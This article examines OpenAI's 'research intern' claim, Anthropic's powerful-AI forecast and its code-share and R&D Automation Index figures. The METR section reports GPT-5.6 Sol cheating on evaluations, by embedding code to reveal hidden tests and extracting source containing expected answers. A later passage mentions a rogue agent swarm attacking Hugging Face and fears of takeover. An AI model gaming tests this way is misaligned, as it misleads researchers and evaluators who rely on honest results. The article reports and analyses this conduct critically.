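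Naam and OpenAI can both be right, even though three working days is 96 times as long as 15 minutes, because Naam counted only the tasks that agents completed without help, while OpenAI's definition allows human direction. If a researcher gives an agent a two-day job and corrects it twice along the way, the agent can meet OpenAI's definition, but Naam would not count the job as a success.

Naam also required 80% success, while OpenAI's definition has no success rate. The 80% standard is especially strict on this data because it allows failure on only 20% of tasks, and agents failed, or needed help, on 14% of even the shortest ones. Some of those failures probably had little to do with task length, so Naam adjusted his November figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Even after that adjustment, the 80% horizon was only 16 minutes. Agents working alone were completing nearly half of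 two-to-four-hour tasks, so the 50% horizon was around two hours, about eight times as long.

Naam's figure is a strong objection to a different claim, that OpenAI's agents work reliably on their own. A researcher who gives an agent a half-hour job and wants to be 80% sure of the result has to check it or be ready to step in. This need for supervision fits poorly with Pachocki's April phrase "mostly autonomously", which OpenAI left out of its definition.

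People who repeat Naam's argument tend to drop its conditions. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises it as a finding that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process, and cites the writer Theo Jaffee for the point that AI hasn't fully automated even the smaller tasks. Jaffee's point is correct if "fully" means every time and without help, but few human interns would meet that standard either.

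### The goal measured against METR's estimates

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so the definition can be compared with measurements from outside OpenAI. If "a few days" again means 24 working hours, and the required success rate is METR's usual 50%, the model needed a time horizon of at least 24 hours to meet the definition.

The answer depends on how METR scored cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

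| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | At least 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Estimates of how much work the same model could do on the same tasks were a day and a half, nearly nine days and almost seven weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

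The "no" and "yes" in the table are only best estimates. The model might have passed even with cheating scored as failure, because the interval extends to 40 hours. It might also have failed with the cheating attempts discarded, because that interval starts at 13 hours.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a research intern. An intern who finds the answer key hasn't done the research, and an AI that games an evaluation at work could mislead the people who rely on the result. But this rule can understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. Discarding the attempts avoids penalising the model for them, but here it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.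 Counting the attempts as successes is hard to defend here, because in real research there is seldom an existing answer to copy.

Under the most suitable rule, the best estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol below the 24-hour mark at 50% success. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's claim. METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its suite has few tasks of this length, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It estimated how long the others take. The tasks are also software tasks with fixed rules, unlike much of what OpenAI's researchers do. In the tests, an agent works without a researcher to correct it.

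The model tested may also not be the one OpenAI was calling an intern. OpenAI didn't name that system, and by September its staff may have been using newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. A better model could have passed the 24-hour mark under the strict rule. The success data in OpenAI's September post ended in July, so they couldn't show what its latest models could do when it made the declaration. The November update extended the data to October, but the success rates in its main findings cover only agents working alone on tasks of up to eight hours.

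METR concluded more firmly that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion doesn't conflict with OpenAI's claim, since an intern that works under direction is a much lower bar than fully automated research.

### OpenAI as judge of its own claim

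News outlets differed in how clearly they said that the judgment was OpenAI's own. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had achieved the goal according to its own metrics. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) attributed the claim to OpenAI in its first sentence but stated it as fact in the headline.

METR's evaluation covered one model's capabilities and risks, not whether OpenAI had reached the research intern goal. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve what METR published. METR said the review had changed none of its conclusions. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that were based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

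OpenAI had an obvious reason to be lenient because it was grading its own work, and it made the most important choices: the definition, the classifier and which results to show. But it also published figures that weakened its case. If it had only wanted to look successful, it would have published just the spending and the 3.1 agent-workdays. Naam needed OpenAI's data on interventions to calculate his 15-minute figure, and in November he credited the company with having "set the bar for transparency" among AI developers.

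There is good evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out well-defined research tasks under human direction by September 2026. Some of those tasks would plausibly have taken a skilled researcher a few days, but readers mostly have to take OpenAI's word for it. The company could have supported that part of the claim by reporting how many tasks of that length its researchers had delegated, how many the agents had completed, and how many hours people had spent correcting the agents' work.

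## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027

Anthropic's milestone is a far more capable system than OpenAI's research intern. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that could direct human researchers as well as follow directions. In March 2025 Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. The company and Amodei have since published several versions of the definition and the date, so whether the forecast fails will depend partly on which version people use to judge it.

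### The 2024 definition

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wanted to describe the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so he needed to say when that period would start. He avoided the term AGI, which he found imprecise and burdened with hype. His powerful AI has six properties:

1. Intelligence: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
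2. Interfaces: it can do whatever a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. This includes ordering materials and directing experiments, and it does all of it better than the most capable people in the world.
3. Independence: people can give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it goes away and does them, asking for clarification when a smart employee would.
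4. Physical tools: it has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Numbers and speed: the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. Cooperation: the copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei summarised all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

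Some of these properties are much harder to achieve than others. Amodei noted in a footnote that models already had the speed in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. The number of copies depends on both the model and how many chips the developer owns, and he expected large enough clusters by about 2027. The interface property is the strictest. A system has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner only in "most" fields, but it has to beat the best people alive at every kind of remote work, so a model that led the world in biology but made mediocre videos would not qualify.

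The list does not include AI R&D. Amodei thought that powerful AI would probably help to create even more powerful AI, but he expected the effect to be smaller than readers might imagine, because more intelligence brings diminishing returns when research is limited by other things, such as the speed of experiments. His main example was biology. He imagined a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments and run them by controlling laboratory robots or by instructing people, as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students. In OpenAI's September definition of the research intern, people instead direct the system.

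### What Anthropic changed in March 2025

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked for advice on a national AI plan. In them, Anthropic defined powerful AI again, this time with four properties.

Anthropic changed the required intelligence from "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner to "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners. This is nominally a lower bar, but no test could distinguish a system that matches a Nobel laureate from one that is slightly better. Anthropic also dropped writing from the list of fields, along with the ability to write extremely good novels.

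Anthropic relaxed the interface property much more. The system now only had to be able to "navigate" the tools people use for digital work, such as a mouse, a keyboard and a browser. It no longer had to outperform the most capable humans at everything they do with those tools. As in Amodei's version, it had to be able to control laboratory equipment and robots, and Anthropic added manufacturing tools.

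Anthropic's shorter definition leaves out the millions of copies in Amodei's essay, their speed and their ability to work together. Anthropic still called powerful AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but the definition doesn't require more than one copy. A system with the four properties would qualify even if it were so expensive that its developer could run only a handful of copies. That system would change the world far less than the one in Amodei's essay, because adding a few researchers at the level of Nobel laureates would not transform science.

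Anthropic may have shortened the definition for a policy document, and it referred officials to the essay for a fuller discussion. Amodei returned to the six properties in January 2026. Anthropic therefore published its most specific date with the four-property version, which is less demanding than the one its chief executive now uses.

### How the date hardened

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He then set timing aside, because the essay was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

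In its submission to OSTP, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It was more confident that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

Anthropic's website summary of the submission said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This changed the earliest possible date into an expected one, so a later arrival would make the summary's forecast wrong but not the submission's. The summary also cut most of 2027 from the window and credited the forecast to Amodei's essay, which contains no such sentence.

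Whoever wrote the summary may have been trying to shorten a cautious sentence. But Anthropic still had the same wording on its site in late November 2026, after the forecast period had begun.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, noted the mismatch in November 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He called the stronger wording strange but didn't dismiss it as a slip, because Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt knew of nobody else at Anthropic, apart from Amodei, who expected powerful AI so soon.

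The implied probability depends heavily on the wording. Greenblatt read "we expect" as more than 50% and "could" as perhaps 25%. He took the promise about the current administration to imply roughly 80% by January 2029, which is compatible with either figure for early 2027. For the sake of argument, he assumed Anthropic meant about 50%.

### Greenblatt's test

Nobody can observe directly whether a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so Greenblatt asked what work a system with Amodei's properties could take over. He arrived at three kinds:

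- AI R&D. AI could advance AI with almost no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would. It could still ask people now and then which of two priorities mattered more.
- Remote scientific work in most fields. In any one company or laboratory, AI could do nearly all the research that doesn't require someone to be physically present, once it had learned the background.
- Most office work that people can do remotely. There would be enough copies to take over a substantial part of such work in the United States, perhaps more than a quarter, if developers used their computers for that and regulators allowed it.

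He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these at the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, because he took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but allowed the first half.

AI R&D is the most important item because he thought it was the clearest implication of the forecast and the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. It is also a much higher bar than the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which AI would meet just by doubling the pace of progress.

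Greenblatt's test can show that the forecast failed but not that it came true. Suppose that in June 2027 a model can run AI research by itself but is a poor chemist and can't do an ordinary office job. The test would not show that the forecast had failed, even though the model would not meet either of Anthropic's definitions. The test also relies on the word "obviously", so people would probably disagree about borderline cases.

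Anthropic had left several points open, so Greenblatt had to guess what it meant. "Powerful AI" might refer to a range of ability, with Amodei's six properties describing the middle of the range and the forecast referring only to the start of the range. Greenblatt thought this would be misleading, given how Anthropic had presented the forecast. Greenblatt also considered that a system could be smarter than a Nobel laureate but lack the variety of minds found in a large company. Such a system might be able to do any single job but still need a lot of human help to run an organisation.

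He also couldn't tell whether "hours, days, or weeks" meant how long a task would take a person or how long the AI would work alone. Jakub Pachocki's descriptions of OpenAI's research intern had the same ambiguity, but here the difference is enormous because Amodei's powerful AI is 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If it never had to wait for anything, it would finish a 40-hour week of human work in 24 minutes to four hours. If it ran day and night for a week, it would do as much as one person does in ten months to eight years of full-time work.

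Amodei's phrase, tasks that "take hours, days, or weeks to complete", fits both interpretations. Anthropic's 2025 version suggests running time, because it describes a system that can "reason through complex tasks over extended periods". The shorter definition may therefore require more independence, though it is easier to meet in most other ways.

### Why Greenblatt put the chance at 6%

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, which he still considered very concerning. He disagreed with the forecast's timing, but thought that AI at least this capable was more likely than not within ten years.

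The only intermediate predictions Greenblatt knew of from Anthropic were Amodei's, about how much code AI would write, and Greenblatt thought the share of code was a poor measure of progress. So he wrote a timeline to fit Anthropic's forecast, working backwards from a powerful AI system that finishes training in March 2027. He started from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, and compressed its timeline to about 60% of its original length so that powerful AI would arrive by that date.

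| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most engineering tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most engineering tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | Virtually all AI R&D |
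| March 2027 | Not applicable | Powerful AI |

He mainly argued that the existing trend pointed to far slower progress. If METR's time horizons kept growing as they had, AI would complete half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. He also suspected that real work inside AI companies was harder than METR's test tasks, and estimated that a model's time horizon on that work was about half as long. By December 2026, he expected AI to complete tasks of nearly a day and to make research engineers about 1.75 times as fast. His timeline for Anthropic had AI reaching roughly that level in March.

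One objection is that AI will speed up AI research, so progress will become faster than the current trend. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen eventually but thought it would come too late. Engineering is only one part of AI research, and he estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster.

METR's later findings at Anthropic fit this estimate surprisingly well. Staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive, but METR's best guesses imply that AI progress was only about 80% faster. The match could easily be a coincidence because both figures were so uncertain.

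Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. He was less certain because the useful part of the trend was short, since AI could barely do software engineering on its own eighteen months earlier, and because companies had not yet tried hard at that time to train models for long tasks. But he still thought powerful AI probably would not arrive by early 2027, even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026. AI often needs more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones, and some of the last skills may be especially hard to teach. Powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was automated.

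### Where progress stood against the timeline

The outcome in 2026 was mixed. By September, METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of three-hour tasks, a level that Greenblatt's trend did not reach until the end of the year. This gives some support to people who thought that progress would beat the trend.

Progress still appears to have been well behind the timeline that Anthropic's forecast required. Greenblatt's method allows a rough check. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when the timeline had AI completing most two-week tasks (80 working hours). Halving METR's three estimates for the model gives less than six hours, about 36 hours and at least 135 hours. Only the last exceeds 80 hours, and it counts cheating as success. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, whereas the timeline had AI completing most many-month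 tasks by September.

Neither comparison is conclusive, because both concern OpenAI's models and Anthropic may have had better ones in private. But the gap is very wide. Greenblatt planned to raise his estimated probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%, even if AI capabilities in June 2026 had matched the timeline.

### Amodei's statements in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be considerably further off. One to two years from that month is January 2027 to January 2028, which excludes the "late 2026" on Anthropic's website. He saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few, which is clearly a softer forecast than "we expect".

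Press coverage did not always keep this caution. Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as" the next one to two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same passage as Amodei's "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses within a year or two.

By January Amodei had also changed his view of AI that builds AI. In 2024 he had expected it to have a limited effect, but now he wrote that this feedback loop was already speeding up Anthropic's work. He thought it might be only one to two years before one generation of AI could autonomously build the next. That milestone is close to the first item in Greenblatt's test, and Amodei gave it the same date as powerful AI.

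In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was "likely" if scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer". Counted from June, that meant mid-2027 to mid-2028, about five months later than the dates he gave in January. But "a year or two" is a loose phrase, and the shift is too small to prove that he had changed his mind. He had also become more confident in one respect, replacing "a decent chance" with "likely", though only on the condition that scaling continued.

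Amodei's imagined country also grew, from millions of copies in his definition to 50 million geniuses in his January essay, which set the scene in about 2027, and 100 million in what he wrote in June. He used these figures as illustrations rather than forecasts, but they suggest that he never adopted the shorter definition, in which the number of copies doesn't matter.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down. He believed AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He hoped slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

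Before expressing that last hope, Amodei had mostly described when powerful AI would arrive if progress continued. Now he wanted to change the date, so a deliberate slowdown could cause his forecast to fail, as it could with OpenAI's goal for March 2028.

So far, Anthropic has delayed its own work only slightly. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on later ones (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström wrote that the 14 days were so inadequate that he was almost speechless. The two measures add up to about two months, which couldn't explain why powerful AI arrived a year or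 more later than forecast, if it does.

Anthropic's delay is also a weak excuse because the company forecast that powerful AI systems would emerge, without saying that it would build them itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a web article on the reaction to Amodei's announcement, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If one of Google's models had the required properties, Anthropic's forecast would have been right.

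### What can be judged in December 2026

None of these statements includes a claim that powerful AI has arrived, and the most recent one implies that it hasn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) refers to a world where many organisations "can build powerful AI", but he does so to explain why developers' choices matter. According to Freedom Bunker's paraphrase of a later passage, he thinks AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future.

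If so, AI has not yet met the first item in Greenblatt's test. This also suggests that AI has not met Anthropic's own definitions, even though they don't mention AI R&D. Millions of copies, each better than a Nobel laureate at programming, mathematics and engineering and able to work alone for weeks, should be able to train another model. If they can't, they probably lack one of those properties.

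Some parts of the definition are much closer to being met. AI met the speed requirement from the beginning, and OpenAI's recent mathematical manuscripts suggest that it can now prove some unsolved theorems, if the proofs hold. AI can also work alone for hours on some tasks. The evidence is weakest for tasks that take weeks and for ability across most fields, not just mathematics and programming.

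The forecast itself is still open. How long it stays open depends on the wording:

| Statement | Wording | When it could be shown wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Never, because it gives only a possible earliest date |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never, for the same reason |
| Anthropic, same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
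| Anthropic, web summary | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Start of July 2027, on Greenblatt's reading |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "a decent chance" in one to two years | Never, because a decent chance can fail to come off |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely" if scaling lasts "a year or two longer" | Mid-2028, and only weakly |

Only the web summary's forecast can be proven wrong soon. A miss would be weaker evidence than a success. If Anthropic meant 50% and Greenblatt 6%, they gave a miss chances of 50% and 94%, so it would favour Greenblatt's view by a little less than two to one. The arrival of powerful AI by July would favour Anthropic's by more than eight to one. If Anthropic meant only 25%, a miss would barely help decide between them. For this reason, Greenblatt thought that people shouldn't change their minds much after a single miss, but he wanted those who had made the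 prediction to admit that it had failed.

Outsiders may not know the answer in July. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so its best system could stay inside the company for some time. But in September Amodei promised outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to the company similar to that of employees. These evaluators would be well placed to see whether people were still needed to build the next model, and the public could learn the answer if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

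## Anthropic's figures for how much of its code and research Claude does

In March 2025, the month Anthropic published its forecast of powerful AI, Amodei told an interviewer that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Although the number and deadline made this forecast look much easier to check than the one about powerful AI, people disagreed about whether it had come true, because Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant or what counted as code. Anthropic has since published more precise figures for how much of its coding and research is done by Claude, its family of AI models.

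### The 90% forecast

Amodei's deadline fell between June and September 2025. He was less sure about his twelve-month forecast, saying only that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" by then, which no outcome could disprove. He also expected programmers to keep specifying what a program should do and how its overall design should work, so even AI that wrote every line would not be working alone.

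In September, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The next month, he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude now wrote 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

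He had narrowed the claim twice, first from code in general to code at a few companies, and then to code on some of those companies' teams. Journalists mostly reported only the first half of his answer, as in the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had probably failed, even if Amodei had meant only Anthropic. He relied on Amodei's statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged, meaning those it accepted into code that other staff might use. Some teams had reached 90%, but he thought they were a minority.

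Greenblatt didn't consider this a terrible miss. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei gave the forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and Greenblatt expected it to take 9 to 15 months. He thought the result favoured his own view over Amodei's by a little more than two to one. He was more concerned that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the miss, and worried that Anthropic wouldn't clearly admit it either if powerful AI didn't arrive by early 2027.

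### Whose code and which code

The Information put the question to Claude, which graded the forecast "F". Claude took it to cover all code everywhere, and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but Fortune (2026) reported similarly low shares outside the leading AI companies. The answer changes enormously with the code that one counts:

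| Code counted | AI's share | Date | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production code | 20–25% | Autumn 2025 | Claude, asked by The Information |
| Python functions on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in the United States | About 29% | January 2026 | A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune |
| Microsoft's code | About 30% | April 2025 | Its chief executive, cited by Fortune |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 | Greenblatt |
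| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | October 2025 | Greenblatt |
| Lines merged by some Anthropic teams | About 90% | October 2025 | Greenblatt |
| Anthropic's code, company-wide | 70–90% | January 2026 | An Anthropic spokesperson, cited by Fortune |

Amodei's forecast nearly came true on time only if it is read as applying to a very small part of the software industry and using a very broad definition of code. Greenblatt preferred to count merged lines because that is what people usually mean by how much code an engineer has written. He also excluded data that AI generates for training other models, because counting it could push AI's share close to 100% even if engineers wrote as much code as before.

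Throwaway scripts arguably should count at a company that does research. A researcher may write a script, run one experiment and delete it, and that experiment may matter more than a month of merged code. But AI also makes such scripts so easy to write that people produce many more of them, including ones that hardly matter. Greenblatt thought this was why a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, by contrast, reports that Amodei said teams were roughly 10 times as productive.

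Useful output rises tenfold if engineers write as much code as before, AI adds nine lines for each of theirs, and every line is equally useful. The last condition is the doubtful one.

### Over 80% of merged code in May 2026

Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain what it included. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* did so. It reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

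A footnote defines the figure as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders had estimated 90% or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated.

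Even with this explanation, news outlets gave different figures from the same report. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the measured share, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the higher one.

Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that Claude's true share was well above 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, when AI wrote very little of it. If Claude had written only 80%, people would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. This is hard to believe, since Anthropic quotes an employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. If people wrote only as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 88%. This estimate is rough because it combines a typical engineer's output with a company-wide share. Still, it suggests that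 Amodei's 90% was nearly right for Anthropic by spring 2026, more than half a year after his deadline.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. It also found that human review had become a bottleneck because Claude wrote code faster than people could review it.

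The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to how independently it works. In January 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. According to the company's later measurements, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February. Both figures can be true because a researcher can plan an experiment, have Claude write all the code in small pieces, and correct each piece.

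### How the R&D Automation Index works

Anthropic published those later measurements on 17 September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which reports the share of the company's AI R&D at each level of automation. It uses the scale that Epoch AI had proposed in June, with "AL" for "automation level":

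| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
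| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic appears to define AL5, the top level, more strictly than Epoch AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that an AL5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Epoch AI's definition allows a little human involvement and applies to single tasks, such as watching a training run, in which AI doesn't have to find a problem worth solving. A company using Epoch AI's definition might therefore report some AL5 work where Anthropic would report none.

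To build the index, Anthropic first listed the tasks its researchers and engineers do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

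By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% was at AL3 (where Claude collaborates) or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it. Anthropic found no area of its measured R&D where Claude was fully autonomous.

### How firm the 26% is

Counting the work above a threshold can make steady progress look sudden. If Claude improved a little at many tasks that were already close to AL4, they could all reach that level within a few months. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is therefore a poor basis for predicting when Claude will lead all of the work. Extrapolating from it would also assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones.

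A small error by the judge could also have a large effect, because so much work is just one level below AL4. If the judge mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other errors, the true share would be about 19%. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A Claude judge might have the same weaknesses as the Claude model that did the task, and so overlook a mistake that somebody later had to fix.

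If people were already working with Claude at AL3 on a large part of the research in February, and the same judge rated both months, a consistently lenient judge would probably have rated more than 1% at AL4 in February too. Leniency could therefore inflate the 26%, but it would be unlikely to produce most of the rise.

Written records also cover research unevenly. Agents log nearly everything they do, while two researchers can decide in conversation to drop a project and never write it down. An index that starts from documents may therefore miss some of the work where people make the most important choices.

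The result also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose Claude leads a team's 80 debugging tasks and people make its 20 planning decisions. Claude leads 80% of the tasks, but if each debugging task takes a person ten minutes and each decision takes five hours, it leads only 12% of the work measured in human hours. Neither way of counting is wrong, but an index based on human hours would give less and less weight to the tasks AI had taken over, because people would spend so little time on them.

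### What "Claude leads" means

On the scale, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work, while a person asks for the work, supervises it and approves the result. In ordinary English, leading a research project means deciding what it is about and telling others what to do, and news reports strengthened the impression that Claude does this. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude drove the work, and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* described Claude as "directing" it.

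An example from Anthropic seems to fit AL4 well. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. The engineer, not Claude, had decided that the crashes needed fixing, and it was easy to tell when they had stopped.

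In a larger research project of this kind, which Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

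Choosing what to do next is a better test of leadership in the usual sense. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model five months earlier, was 51%.

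But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher did badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the two results imply that Mythos Preview would beat the researcher on most decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The test supports Anthropic's claim that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude should set the direction of research.

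METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic supports this. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose comments appear in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of its conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work, or even three-quarters, while people still supplied the few ideas that mattered most.

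### Whether another laboratory could use the index

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other AI companies could reproduce the index if third parties validated the results, but acknowledges that there are no standard methods yet. Another company could adopt the scale, since Epoch AI has published its definitions, examples and a list of more than sixty tasks. Getting two companies to give the same work the same rating is harder.

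AL3 and AL4 are especially hard to tell apart. At AL3 a person directs the work closely, while at AL4 a person corrects its course. If a researcher steps in five times during a two-day task, judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is close direction or course correction. The scale doesn't specify how many interventions or hours of human help separate the two levels.

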